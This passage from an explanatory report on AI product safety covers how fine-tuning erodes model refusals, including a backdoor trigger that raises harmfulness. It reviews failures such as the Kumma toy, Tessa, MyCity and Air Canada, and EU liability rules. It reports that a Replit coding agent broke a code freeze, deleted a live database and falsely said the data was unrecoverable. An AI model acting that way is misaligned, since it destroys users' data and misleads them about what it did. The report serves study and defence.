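- They found that refusals were easy to restore. A few safety examples were enough, and simply starting each answer with a fixed refusal-like phrase cut the success rate of harmful requests by 50% without any retraining.

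They also measured how sensitive the model's behaviour was to small changes in its weights. In one part of the last layer, this sensitivity grew 11.2-fold for refusals but only 1.2-fold for science questions. This may explain why a little training can ruin a model's refusals while barely affecting its knowledge.

The two explanations are compatible, since one concerns the start of the answer and the other the network's final layers. If both are right, a provider's activation detector might still work on a fine-tuned model that no longer refuses, because the model's activations would still contain the information it needs.

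### Two security models with weak refusals

A developer whose model refuses too little can try to compensate with other safeguards. Cisco did this with two small models for cybersecurity work. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) describes the first, a chat model. Cisco started from a version of Llama 3.1 that had not yet been trained as a chatbot, so there was little refusal training to lose, and it added no dedicated safety training. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the second, which reasons step by step before it answers.

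Cisco tested both on 400 harmful prompts from HarmBench, a public benchmark:

| Configuration | Prompts refused or answered safely | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 92% | 32 |
| Chat model with Llama Guard | 99% | 4 |
| Reasoning model, no system prompt | 54.25% | 183 |
| Reasoning model with system prompt | 93% | 28 |
| Reasoning model with system prompt and Llama Guard | 98.25% | 7 |

The system prompt removed 155 of the reasoning model's 183 failures, and the guard model removed 21 of the remaining 28. The prompt isn't necessarily the better safeguard, because Cisco added the guard second, and the guard alone might have caught many of the failures the prompt removed.

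Much of the reasoning model's protection therefore comes from text that anyone can change. If the tutor company downloaded the model and wrote its own system prompt about homework, the share of harmful prompts handled safely might be closer to 54% than 93%. The chat model has a default system prompt that developers can override too.

These results show that a model with weak refusals can be part of a product that handles plainly harmful requests well. They are much weaker evidence that the product would withstand attackers, because the prompts were fixed in advance and Cisco warns that it hasn't trained the chat model to resist jailbreaks. The guard model that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested looked excellent until they tried a different kind of attack. The prompts are also public, so Llama Guard's makers could have trained it on similar ones.

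The pass rate also doesn't cover harmless requests. These matter a great deal for a security product, because an analyst's ordinary question about malware can look just like an attacker's.

Small differences between the scores mean little. The chat model scored 95% on 400 HarmBench prompts in Cisco's second report and 92% in the first. That is a difference of 12 prompts, more than half the 21-prompt gap between the reasoning model's last two configurations.

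### Preventing or repairing the damage

Developers can try to protect a model's refusals by filtering the training data, limiting how training changes the weights, or restoring the refusals afterwards.

Ordinary filters remove training examples that look harmful. Qi and colleagues tested this approach on 100 harmful instructions paired with harmful answers. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged only 17% of the instructions and 21% of the answers, while GPT-4 flagged all the examples. But even a perfect filter would leave a harmless dataset untouched, and fine-tuning on one can still weaken a model's safeguards.

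GradShield, the method from Hu and colleagues, instead estimates what each example would do to the model. It uses *gradients*, which give the direction in which changing the weights would raise a quantity fastest. In simplified form,

**harm score = (gradient of the example's training loss) · (gradient of the safety score)**

The dot means multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the results. Training moves the weights against the first gradient, so if the two gradients point in similar directions, training on the example lowers the safety score. GradShield removes the examples with the highest harm scores. In tests that mixed four ordinary datasets with three kinds of harmful data, it kept the success rate of harmful requests below 6%, and the models remained good at their tasks.

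Guo and colleagues' results raise doubts about how far this extends. Whether they chose harmless examples by gradient or at random, fine-tuning on them damaged safety to a similar degree. If every example in a harmless dataset does a little damage, there may be no small group of bad ones to remove. GradShield also assumes that the provider's safety test is reliable, and it isn't designed for data built to defeat that test. *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* (An, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that two guard models blocked much less of the harmful training data when it was disguised.

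A developer can also add safety examples to the training data. When Qi and colleagues mixed 500 of them into Alpaca, GPT-3.5's harmfulness rate after fine-tuning was 19.7%, compared with 31.8% without them. Using 1,000 examples gave no further improvement (22.1%), and both rates were far above the 5.5% measured before fine-tuning.

Other methods limit how training changes the weights. The most common, *LoRA*, trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Guo and colleagues found that LoRA reduced the damage from small datasets but protected less as datasets grew. This is consistent with Fraser and colleagues, who used LoRA with about 14,600 examples and still found large increases in harm.

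Another approach restricts how fine-tuning changes the model only in the first few tokens of its answers. An and colleagues found this unreliable when the harmful material could come anywhere in an answer. Their own method compares a safe model with an unsafe one during training. The model being trained learns little from any token that the unsafe model rates as much more likely than the safe one does. This preserved safety in their tests, but the developer has to keep an unsafe model.

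Restoring refusals afterwards can work very well, but the results vary by subject. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ENCHTABLE*, extract a *safety vector*, the change in weights that safety training produces, from a well-behaved model with the same architecture. They then add a scaled version to the fine-tuned model:

**repaired weights = fine-tuned weights + scaled safety vector**

Fine-tuning for programming had left one model giving unsafe answers to 80.2% of test questions. The repair reduced this to 4.6%, close to the 3% that Wu and colleagues use as a safety threshold. It also reduced a medical model's rate from 8.3% to 0.2%. But an older method of the same type, which had done even better on the programming model, raised the medical model's rate from 8.3% to 23.3%. A developer therefore has to test the repaired model and can't rely on a method's results in another field. The repair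 also needs access to the weights, so the tutor company couldn't use it on a hosted model.

### What a developer can still rely on

How much of a provider's safety claims a developer can keep depends on who trains the model and who runs it:

| Provider's claim | Hosted model, unmodified | Fine-tuned and run by the provider | Open weights, fine-tuned and run by the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model refuses most harmful requests | Applies to the tested version, but the developer should check it with its own system prompt | Test again | Test again |
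| Classifiers and staff watch for misuse | Applies as far as the contract allows | Applies as far as the contract allows | Does not apply |
| The provider tests models before release | Applies | Applies only if the provider also tests fine-tuned versions | Applies only to the original |
| The model lacks a dangerous skill | Applies unless the wrapper supplies the skill | Test again if the new data could teach it | Test again if the new data could teach it |
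| The provider's app shows warnings or links to official sources | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply |

In an assessment of the developer's own safeguards, fine-tuning counts as a change of base model. The component test of the input filter is still valid, but the output filter's miss rate needs to be measured again. Modifying the model may also give the developer new legal duties.

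If the tutor company retrains its model every term, it gets a new model each time, even if the data and settings stay the same. It should test the exact version that pupils will use, with the product's system prompt and temperature. Asking each question several times would help, because Fraser and colleagues found that one model refused a hateful request on one attempt and fulfilled it on another. The company should also record results separately for each kind of harm, since fine-tuning can weaken some safeguards more than others, and include ordinary homework questions to check that the model hasn't become overcautious.

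Such a test is better at finding accidental damage than deliberate damage. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned a model to have a hidden trigger, and its harmfulness rate was 4.2% on the ordinary test but 63.3% when the trigger was present. The tutor company knows where its own training data came from, but if it downloaded a model that a stranger had fine-tuned for teaching, a good test result wouldn't rule out a trigger like this.

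## Products that failed, and which layer was at fault

Testers who examine a product before its release can choose what to send it. After a product has failed in public, an investigator usually starts with one bad answer and has to work out which part of the product should have prevented it. Two questions help:

- **The model question:** with the same wrapper, would a different base model have prevented the failure?
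- **The wrapper question:** with the same base model, would a different wrapper have prevented it?

The answer to both can be yes, as one of these examples from the homework tutor illustrates:

| Would a different model have prevented it? | Would a different wrapper have prevented it? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The model makes a subtle mistake in chemistry that no available filter would recognise |
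| No | Yes | The software attaches another pupil's record to a question without saying whose it is |
| Yes | Yes | The model ignores the instruction about hazards, and the output filter misses the answer |
| No | No | A child receives a correct warning about bleach and ignores it |

When changing either the model or the wrapper would have prevented the harm, each company can truthfully say that the other could have prevented it. An investigator also can't divide the cause into shares that add up to 100%. Suppose she replays the conversation 200 times and gets the dangerous answer 30 times. With another model she gets it twice, and with the original model and a better output filter in the wrapper she gets it once. Changing the model would have prevented 93% of the failures and changing the wrapper would have prevented 97%, which adds up to 190%.

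A fair comparison uses an alternative model or wrapper that the developer could have obtained at the time and that would still have served the product's purpose. A wrapper that blocked every message would have prevented the failure, but nobody could have used it as a tutor.

The investigator needs to replay the conversation many times because a model's answers vary. In this example, the dangerous answer appears in 15% of runs. If the company made a repair that had no effect and replayed the conversation once, it would have an 85% chance of getting a good answer and might think the repair had worked. Even ten replays would all give good answers about 20% of the time.

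Outsiders can rarely replay a product's failure because they have neither the software built around the model nor the logs. They have to rely on what journalists, consumer groups and the companies have published.

### A teddy bear with a choice of models

FoloToy, a company in Singapore, sells a $99 talking teddy bear called Kumma. The bear uses OpenAI's GPT-4o unless its owner picks another model on a website. For *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) tested Kumma and two rival toys for the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group. They asked the toys where to find dangerous objects in the house, and raised adult topics in conversations that lasted up to an hour.

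| | Kumma (teddy bear) | Curio's Grok (stuffed rocket) | Miko 3 (small robot) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | GPT-4o by default | Not stated, but OpenAI and Perplexity may receive the child's data | Not stated |
| Age setting in the tests | None available | 5 | 5 |
| Objects it helped to find | Knives, pills, matches and plastic bags | Plastic bags | Matches and plastic bags |
| Adult topics in long conversations | Discussed sex explicitly | Kept to its limits | Had little or no memory of earlier messages |

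Early in a conversation, all three toys tended to avoid adult topics, although Kumma often gave some information before it changed the subject. In conversations of more than ten minutes, Kumma became sexually explicit and brought up sexual topics that the researchers hadn't mentioned. The researchers also switched Kumma to a large model from the French company Mistral and asked how to light a match. Kumma gave detailed steps and warned that matches are for grown-ups.

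Kumma gave unsafe answers with models from two companies, which suggests that its wrapper did little to make up for the weaknesses of either. The published results don't compare the two models on the same questions, though, so they don't show whether the choice of model mattered. GPT-4o might have declined to explain how to light a match, and Mistral's model might have declined to talk about sex.

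The rival toys provide some evidence about the wrapper's role. Murray and colleagues thought that at least three of the four toys they bought relied partly on some version of ChatGPT. One of the four couldn't stay online long enough for the full test. If Curio's Grok ran on GPT-4o, a better wrapper could keep that model's responses suitable for a five-year-old, at least in these conversations. But Curio's fine print names the companies involved and not the model, so Grok may have done better because its model was better.

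Miko 3 shows how a wrapper can make a long conversation safer without a filter. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation grows. Miko 3 normally kept nothing from one message to the next, so its model never had to process a long conversation. When a researcher told the robot his favourite colour and then asked what it was, the robot couldn't answer. FoloToy could have compromised, for example by sending the model only the last few exchanges, though a child would probably have found its bear less fun to talk to.

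The rival toys did better but may still have been unsafe. Common Sense Media (2026), a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, tested three toys with guardrails, including Miko 3, and judged 27% of their outputs unsuitable for children. That figure covers all three toys together and depends on what the testers asked, but it makes Miko 3 a doubtful example of a wrapper that works.

### Suspension, repair and retest

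OpenAI suspended FoloToy a day after PIRG published its report (Harding, 2025, *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*). OpenAI said it did so because the toymaker had violated its policies (OPB, 2025, *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn*). FoloToy stopped selling its toys and began a safety audit.

The toys were back on sale before the end of November. Landymore's *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* reports that FoloToy described a "full week" of review and testing and said it had strengthened its content moderation and added safety rules on its servers. The website for choosing a model now offered two versions of GPT-5.1, which OpenAI had released that month. Landymore suspected that most of the overhaul was the switch from GPT-4o.

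PIRG tested the bear again in December. This time Kumma no longer explained how to light matches or discussed sexual fetishes.

It's tempting to conclude that GPT-5.1 fixed the bear, but FoloToy had changed the model and the wrapper together. To separate their effects, someone would need results for all four combinations:

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrapper before the audit | Unsafe answers in PIRG's first test | No published result |
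| Wrapper after the audit | No published result | Possibly PIRG's December test |

The new model would be enough by itself if the old wrapper did well with GPT-5.1, and the new moderation would be enough by itself if the new wrapper did well with GPT-4o. The December test is only "possibly" a test of GPT-5.1, because Landymore couldn't establish which model the bear used by default after its return.

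FoloToy would have found it hard to fill in the table during its audit. OpenAI had suspended its access, so it presumably needed OpenAI's help to run either model. It also couldn't simply resend the researchers' questions, because in a long conversation each question depends on the toy's previous answer. It would be better to have a program play the child, with the same instructions for every combination, and to repeat each conversation many times. Murray and colleagues stress that the toys often gave different answers to the same question and that their results are only a sample. So a few good conversations in December are weaker evidence that the toy was fixed than the bad ones in November were that it was faulty.

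It is also unclear which model the bear originally used. PIRG's November report names GPT-4o, but Harding names GPT-4o mini, a smaller model. Landymore's article attributes the bear's advice on finding knives and pills to Mistral's model, but PIRG got this advice with the default OpenAI model. Anyone repeating the test from the news coverage could easily choose the wrong model.

Landymore's *Another AI-Powered Children's Toy Just Got Caught Having Wildly Inappropriate Conversations* describes a second toy that became sexually explicit, a rabbit from the Chinese company Alilo. It took about twenty minutes to do so, while Kumma took ten. Alilo advertised the rabbit as running on GPT-4o mini. If that was true, two companies' wrappers failed in much the same way around the same model or a closely related one, which would be a little more evidence that the model was part of the problem. But OpenAI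 told Harding that it had no direct relationship with Alilo and hadn't seen any traffic from the company's domain.

Part of the wrapper question would be fairly easy to answer. FoloToy told PIRG that it used its own moderation system and not OpenAI's filters. As a component test, PIRG could run its transcripts through OpenAI's free moderation filter and count how many of the explicit answers that caused the scandal are flagged. If the filter flagged most of them, a wrapper available to FoloToy for free would have stopped most of the harm.

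OpenAI told Harding that its own safeguards include classifiers to help ensure that nobody uses its services to harm minors. But it suspended FoloToy only after a consumer group had published its findings, and it hasn't said whether the classifiers had flagged any of Kumma's conversations before then. The suspension was also limited, because OpenAI can't stop a toy from using Mistral's model.

Either a model that stays within its limits in long conversations or a competent output filter would probably have prevented the worst answers. A year later, toymakers still weren't using either consistently. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) describes PIRG's tests of seven toys in November 2026. Two of them, a stuffed panda and the same Alilo rabbit, gave sexually explicit answers and told researchers where to find dangerous items. Their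 filters again became less reliable as conversations went on.

### A helpline chatbot whose supplier changed it

FoloToy knew that its bear ran on a language model, but the organisation that offered Tessa, a chatbot for people with eating disorders, says it didn't know that Tessa used one.

In May 2023, the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, announced that a chatbot called Tessa would replace the staff of its helpline. *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot* (Morris, 2023) reports that NEDA took Tessa offline less than a week later. Tessa had recommended losing weight, counting calories and measuring body fat, according to *NEDA Suspends AI Chatbot for Giving Harmful Eating Disorder Advice* (2023). NEDA at first issued a statement dismissing an advocate's complaint, then deleted the statement when it received evidence.

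The researchers tested Tessa as a *rule-based* chatbot, which could only choose from a limited number of answers that people had written in advance. One of them told NPR that the team chose this design because AI wasn't ready for these users (WYSU, 2023). But in 2022 Tessa's supplier, Cass, made a "systems upgrade" that added a question-and-answer feature using generative AI, so Tessa could now produce answers that nobody had written or checked.

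Prewritten answers are a deterministic limit, like the tutor's approved paragraph about bleach. The research on Tessa relied on this limit, so its results stopped applying to the product when Cass removed the limit, even though the chatbot kept its name and purpose. NEDA believed every answer came from a script, so it had good reason at first to doubt a screenshot of an answer that wasn't in the script.

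The answer to the wrapper question is therefore clearly yes. A Tessa limited to approved answers would not have given this advice unless the experts had approved it.

It is harder to say whether the model was at fault because, as with Narayanan and Kapoor's phishing emails, the danger depends on who is asking. A careful model might have avoided the subject of calories if a system prompt had explained that the users had eating disorders. Without that explanation, even a very well-trained model could have given the same advice to a user who didn't mention her illness. The public accounts don't identify the model or its instructions, so we can't tell whether Cass had given it such a prompt.

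Cass and NEDA also disagree about whether NEDA had agreed to the change. Cass's chief executive, Michiel Rauws, told NPR that NEDA's contract covered the new feature. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, replied that nobody had told the charity and that it would not have approved. In a statement to Cheddar News' *How chatbots are replacing humans on eating disorder help line*, NEDA described an arrangement with "zero opportunity for generative programming". Only the contract and the companies' messages could settle this. Whoever is right, NEDA could have asked Tessa a few dozen questions before closing the helpline, and a single unscripted answer would have revealed the change.

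### A city chatbot that got the law wrong

New York City's chatbot for business owners had a more basic problem. Its answers would have been bad for anyone, because they were false.

The city launched the chatbot in autumn 2023 as part of MyCity, its project to combine online services. Reporters from The Markup and THE CITY tested it in 2024. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) describes some of the results. The chatbot's answers implied that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips and that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers. It told users that shops could refuse cash, which a 2020 city law forbids. It also could not correctly state the minimum wage.

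These mistakes probably don't all have the same cause. A minimum wage can change after a model's training ends, so the wrapper has to supply the current figure, and replacing the model would not have been a reliable fix. The rule about tips is older and widely written about, so a better model might well have got it right on its own.

An investigator could find out more from the text that the model received with each question. Suppose a shopkeeper asks whether she can refuse cash:

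- If the text included the 2020 law and the model contradicted it, another model might have answered correctly.
- If the text included an outdated page and the model repeated it faithfully, the wrapper supplied the error. A more obedient model would have repeated it too.
- If the text included nothing relevant, the wrapper failed to find the law, and the model answered when it should have admitted that it didn't know. A change to either could have prevented the false answer.

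The city built the chatbot on Microsoft's cloud platform, and The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI chatbot still active despite widespread evidence* (2024) names a contractor, Nuvalence, that worked on it with a city department. The city, Microsoft or Nuvalence might have held records of the text, but reporters using the public website could see only the answers.

The city's repairs suggest that the wrapper mattered. After the first reports, officials added a warning not to treat the answers as legal or professional advice. Some answers improved, and the chatbot seemed to accept a narrower range of questions. Restricting the questions changes the wrapper and can prevent false answers whatever the model would have produced, but it also makes the product less useful. The warning was a weaker safeguard because it left the false answers in place, and business owners still had to check the law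 themselves, which they had hoped to avoid.

The chatbot stayed online for nearly two years after reporters documented its mistakes. Zohran Mamdani, who became mayor in January 2026, called it "functionally unusable" and said cutting it could save money. By 4 February the city had taken it down, with a notice that its "beta test has ended". The city had plenty of evidence that the chatbot was giving illegal advice, but no rule forced anyone to switch it off, and no test of the model or the filters would have revealed that gap.

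The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* concludes that MyCity's project management and contract oversight were poor. That finding covers the whole system, on which the city had spent $100 million, and the chatbot was only a small part of it. Weak supervision is therefore a plausible explanation for the delay, but the finding isn't evidence about which layer produced the false answers.

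### An instruction that no software enforced

A false answer about the law does harm only if somebody acts on it, but a coding agent can do harm directly. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, found this out in July 2025 while building an application with an AI agent from Replit. The agent writes and runs code from a user's plain-language instructions.

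Lemkin had imposed a *code freeze*, telling the agent to make no more changes without his permission. According to his posts on X, the agent then deleted the application's live database, which held records of more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. It also told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he recovered it with Replit's rollback feature.

The freeze existed only as text in the conversation. The agent still had a working connection to the live database and permission to delete it, so the data was safe only as long as the model followed that text. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion was unacceptable and should never have been possible. He announced that Replit was starting to separate development databases from live ones automatically, and promised a mode for planning with the agent without letting it change anything.

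The answer to the wrapper question is clearest in this case of the four. An agent without access to the live database can't delete it, and nobody has to replay the conversation to confirm that. The answer to the model question is probably yes as well, since many models would have followed such a plain instruction most of the time, but that isn't reliable enough for a popular product. If a model breaks a freeze in one session out of 1,000, and users start 100,000 sessions with a freeze in a year, it will break 100 freezes, and a model ten times as reliable would still break ten.

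Separate databases still leave a risk when the user moves finished changes to the live application, because some of those changes may alter or delete data. Replit or its customer has to add another safeguard, such as a backup before every change or a person's approval for any deletion.

No permission setting would have prevented the false statement about the backup either. A different model might have avoided it, and so might an interface that showed Lemkin his backups so he didn't have to rely on the agent's account. The deletion and the false statement were therefore separate failures with different remedies, although the same agent produced both within a short time.

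Lemkin's screenshots also include the agent's explanation that it had "panicked". This is poor evidence of the cause, because the model generated the explanation afterwards and may have had no reliable record of what led to the earlier command. A log of the exact text the model had received would be far more useful, since it would show whether the instruction about the freeze was still included. If the wrapper had cut or summarised the conversation to save space, the model might never have received the instruction in its original form.

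### What an investigator would need

For any of these products, an investigator could make much more progress with five records:

- the exact version of the model that answered
- everything the model received, including the system prompt, the earlier conversation and any retrieved passages
- the model's draft before any output filter changed or blocked it
- each filter's verdict, with its version and threshold
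- every tool call, with the permissions that applied at the time

With these, the investigator could replay the failure and change one part at a time. She would have to act quickly, because the provider may retire the original model within months. She would also need the company to have kept the records. The homework tutor's company might not have them, since its provider must not retain the conversations of children under thirteen. The company would then have to store its own copy, despite the privacy risks, or try to reproduce the failure with invented conversations.

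In the four public cases, the missing records leave different gaps:

| Case | Missing safeguard | Evidence about the model | Evidence about the wrapper | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumma, 2025 | A reliable output filter, or a limit on how much conversation the model receives | Unsafe answers with both an OpenAI and a Mistral model; better answers after GPT-5.1 became available | Two rival toys did better, possibly with OpenAI models; FoloToy changed its moderation before the retest | Which model ran in each test, and whether either change would have been enough alone |
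| Tessa, 2023 | A restriction to answers that experts had approved | Harmful advice after the supplier added generative AI | The version that researchers tested used only prewritten answers | Which model Cass used, what instructions it received, and whether NEDA had agreed to the change |
| MyCity, 2023–2026 | A check of answers against current law, and a rule for switching the chatbot off | Confident false answers, including some on well-known rules | Some answers improved after the city made changes and seemed to narrow the range of questions | Which model answered, and whether the right legal text reached it |
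| Replit, 2025 | Separate development and live databases | The agent broke an explicit freeze and wrongly told the user that the data was lost | Only an instruction protected the live data; Replit then began separating the databases | What text the model had received before the deletion, and how often other models would have done the same |

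## Who is responsible when the combination fails

Nobody outside the companies knows whether the base model or the toymaker's wrapper made the talking bear Kumma unsafe. A court might still be able to decide who has to pay for a failure like that, because "who is responsible?" can mean three different questions:

1. Who caused the harm?
2. Who could have prevented it most cheaply?
3. Who must pay for the harm, or obey the rules meant to prevent it?

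The first question may have no single answer. For example, either a different model or a better output filter would have prevented the harm from the homework tutor's dangerous directions.

The answer to the second question depends on how many products share the fault. In an invented example, the better filter costs the tutor company €5,000 a year, and retraining the model costs its provider €2 million a year. The filter is far cheaper if only this product has the fault. But if 1,000 products have it, 1,000 filters cost €5 million a year, and retraining the model is cheaper. The tutor company cannot know how many other products are affected.

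Legislators can answer the third question with a rule, such as one that makes the seller of a product pay for harm caused by its defects. They may choose that rule because they think sellers are good at preventing harm, but a judge can apply the rule without answering the other two questions.

### An airline and its chatbot

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that Moffatt could apply for the reduction up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket. Moffatt flew at full price and then applied for the reduction. Air Canada refused because its actual policy didn't allow claims after the journey.

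Moffatt took Air Canada to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims (*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, 2024). The airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website, and ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02 in damages, interest and fees.

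Air Canada gave the Civil Resolution Tribunal no information about what kind of chatbot it was. The decision therefore doesn't depend on whether the chatbot used a language model, who supplied it, or which part went wrong. The tribunal asked only whether the airline had taken reasonable care to make its statements accurate, and whether Moffatt had reasonably relied on them. The chatbot's answer linked to the page with the correct policy, but this didn't help Air Canada, which couldn't explain why customers should have to check one part of its website against another.

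The decision is a weak precedent because small-claims rulings like this one don't bind the courts. Air Canada also defended itself badly, relying on contract terms without producing them. And the tribunal had no reason to consider whether the airline could recover the money from whoever had built the chatbot. But a company that uses a chatbot to serve customers should probably expect courts to treat the chatbot's words as the company's own.

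### What the AI Act requires of each company

The European Union's AI Act mostly assigns duties and leaves compensation to other laws. It distinguishes companies by their role:

| Role | In the tutor's case | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | The company that trained the model | Document the model and inform developers; for the most advanced models, also assess and reduce serious risks |
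| Provider of an AI system | The tutor company | If the system is high-risk, manage its risks and show that it meets requirements for accuracy, robustness and human oversight |
| Deployer | The school | If the system is high-risk, follow its instructions and have competent people oversee it |

The Act lists purposes that can make a system *high-risk*, in fields including education, employment and law enforcement. An AI tutor could fall within the list if it assesses what pupils have learned, but may fall outside it if it only explains homework.

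According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, model providers must tell developers the model's intended tasks and acceptable uses, its technical specifications, what developers need to integrate it, and the type and origin of its training data. This list doesn't include the results of safety tests. Providers must also document how they tested the model and what they found, but this document is for the EU's AI Office and national authorities, which receive it on request (European Commission, 2025).

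The information for developers is supposed to help them understand the model's capabilities and limitations, so a good provider might include some test results anyway. But the tutor company could receive everything on the list and still not know how often the model produces harmful drafts. If it used a free, open-source model, it might not be entitled even to the information on the list, because providers of such models don't have to document them for developers unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls *systemic risk*.

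The tutor company would have a stronger claim if the tutor were high-risk. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, explains that suppliers of components, including models, must then agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and technical access the provider needs. The tutor company could use that agreement to ask for test results or early access to a new model version.

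In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. As Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes, the amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems, most of which would have applied from August 2026. It left the dates for model providers alone:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose models |
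| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties with fines |
| 2 August 2027 | Models released before August 2025 must comply too |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk systems in fields such as education and employment |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk systems built into products that EU safety law already covers |

A company selling a high-risk tutor doesn't have to meet the requirements for high-risk systems until December 2027, but before then the Commission can enforce the duties of the company that makes the tutor's model.

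### When a change makes someone else the provider

The provider of an AI system can change after the system is on sale. The summary on the European Commission's *Article 25* page lists three ways another organisation can become the provider of a high-risk system. It can put its own name on the system, modify it substantially, or change its purpose so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider then loses its duties as provider but has to cooperate with the new one.

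If the school started using the tutor's progress records to grade pupils, it might become the provider of a high-risk system even if it didn't change the code. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, considers a less clear case, in which university teachers use a general-purpose assistant to write exam questions and sample solutions, then mark the answers by hand. It's uncertain whether this use is close enough to a high-risk purpose to make the university a provider. Schnurr wants the Commission to clarify such cases, and worries that a low threshold would turn many ordinary users into providers. Apple, Microsoft and others supported the series the paper belongs to, though Schnurr alone is responsible for its views.

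A *conformity assessment* checks that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. A change to the system is *substantial* if the original provider didn't plan for it in that assessment and it either affects whether the system meets the requirements or alters the system's purpose. In one of Schnurr's examples, the vendor of a system for screening job applicants replaces the underlying model with a newer one, which significantly affects the system's accuracy. Whether the vendor needs a new assessment depends partly on whether the first one covered such updates.

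This gives vendors a reason to describe future changes broadly. But anticipating a new model isn't evidence that the product will be safe with it, since the same wrapper can make one model safer and another less safe. A plan would be much more useful if it named the tests the complete system must pass after each model change.

Schnurr points out that when a vendor does need a new assessment, the EU's general guide to product rules lets it keep earlier tests of anything the change doesn't affect. For the tutor, these could include the component test of the input filter.

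Rules that apply to each system separately can also miss a failure of the combination. Schnurr describes a hospital where one AI system estimates how risky an operation is for each patient, and another uses that estimate to decide how sensitive the patient's alarms should be after the operation. A routine update makes the first system more accurate for elderly patients. The alarm system may then work less well, even though it hasn't changed, because its maker tested it with the old estimates. Neither system has undergone a substantial modification on its own.

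### Where a third of the compute comes from

A developer that fine-tunes a model might also become the provider of a new *model*. The Act doesn't specify when this happens, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) propose that a developer becomes the provider if its modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's "indicative criterion" is whether the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

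Training computation is typically proportional to the size of the model multiplied by the amount of training data. The model stays about the same size during ordinary fine-tuning, so the share is roughly

**share of compute ≈ text processed in fine-tuning ÷ text processed in the original training**

Suppose the tutor company fine-tunes its model on 10,000 exchanges of 500 tokens each, going through them three times, for a total of 15 million tokens. If the original training used 15 trillion tokens, the fine-tuning used one millionth as many. The company would have to process over 300,000 times as much text to reach the threshold.

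If a developer doesn't know how much computation the original training took and can't estimate it, the developer uses a fixed threshold instead. The threshold is a third of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other models.

The criterion does not reliably indicate whether a model still refuses harmful requests, since fine-tuning on as few as 100 harmless examples has removed most of a model's refusals. A company could undo much of a provider's safety training while staying far below the threshold, and training a model on medical textbooks could exceed the threshold without making the model more dangerous.

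The European Commission had other purposes for the threshold. It argues that a modification above the threshold probably uses enough new data to justify rules on documentation and copyright, and that the original provider couldn't reasonably foresee how such a large modification would change systemic risk. Compute seems a reasonable measure for the first purpose but a much weaker one for the second, because removing a dangerous model's refusals may increase systemic risk even if the model learns nothing new.

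The guidelines leave some room for such cases because the basic test is whether the change is significant, and compute is only an indicator. But the European Commission's FAQ describes the threshold much more strictly, as the specific circumstance in which a developer becomes a provider. Neither document is legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

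One alternative would be to test the model's behaviour after fine-tuning and give the developer new duties if the model became less safe. This would track safety more closely, but developers would find it harder to predict whether they would have new duties. They can calculate compute before training begins, while the result of a safety test depends on the benchmark and the scoring method. It might be better to keep the compute rule for documentation and require a safety test after any fine-tuning.

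A developer that becomes a model provider by modifying an existing model usually has to document only its modification and the data it used. If the original model posed systemic risk, however, the developer also takes on the additional duties for such models and must notify the Commission. A developer below the threshold can still be the provider of an AI system and may have to compensate people harmed by its product.

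### Software as a defective product

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, deals with compensation. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, while the 1985 directive it replaces continues to cover older ones. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to update their national laws to comply.

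The new directive expressly counts software as a product. DataGuidance's *EU* notice on the directive's publication adds that developers of AI systems should count as manufacturers. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, given the needs of its intended users. A homework tutor for ten-year-olds therefore has to meet a higher standard than a tool for chemists built on the same model.

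Suppose the tutor's directions lead a child to mix two cleaning products, and the gas injures her. Her parents have to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but they don't have to show that anyone was careless. The tutor company is liable for the whole tutor, including any defective component it has built in.

The model provider may also be liable if a defect in the model made the tutor defective. A model that runs on the provider's machines probably counts as a component, because the definition includes digital services that a product needs to perform one of its functions, and the tutor needs the model to answer questions.

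The provider has a defence if it proves that the defect is due to the design of the finished product, or to instructions from the product's manufacturer. The strength of this defence depends on what went wrong:

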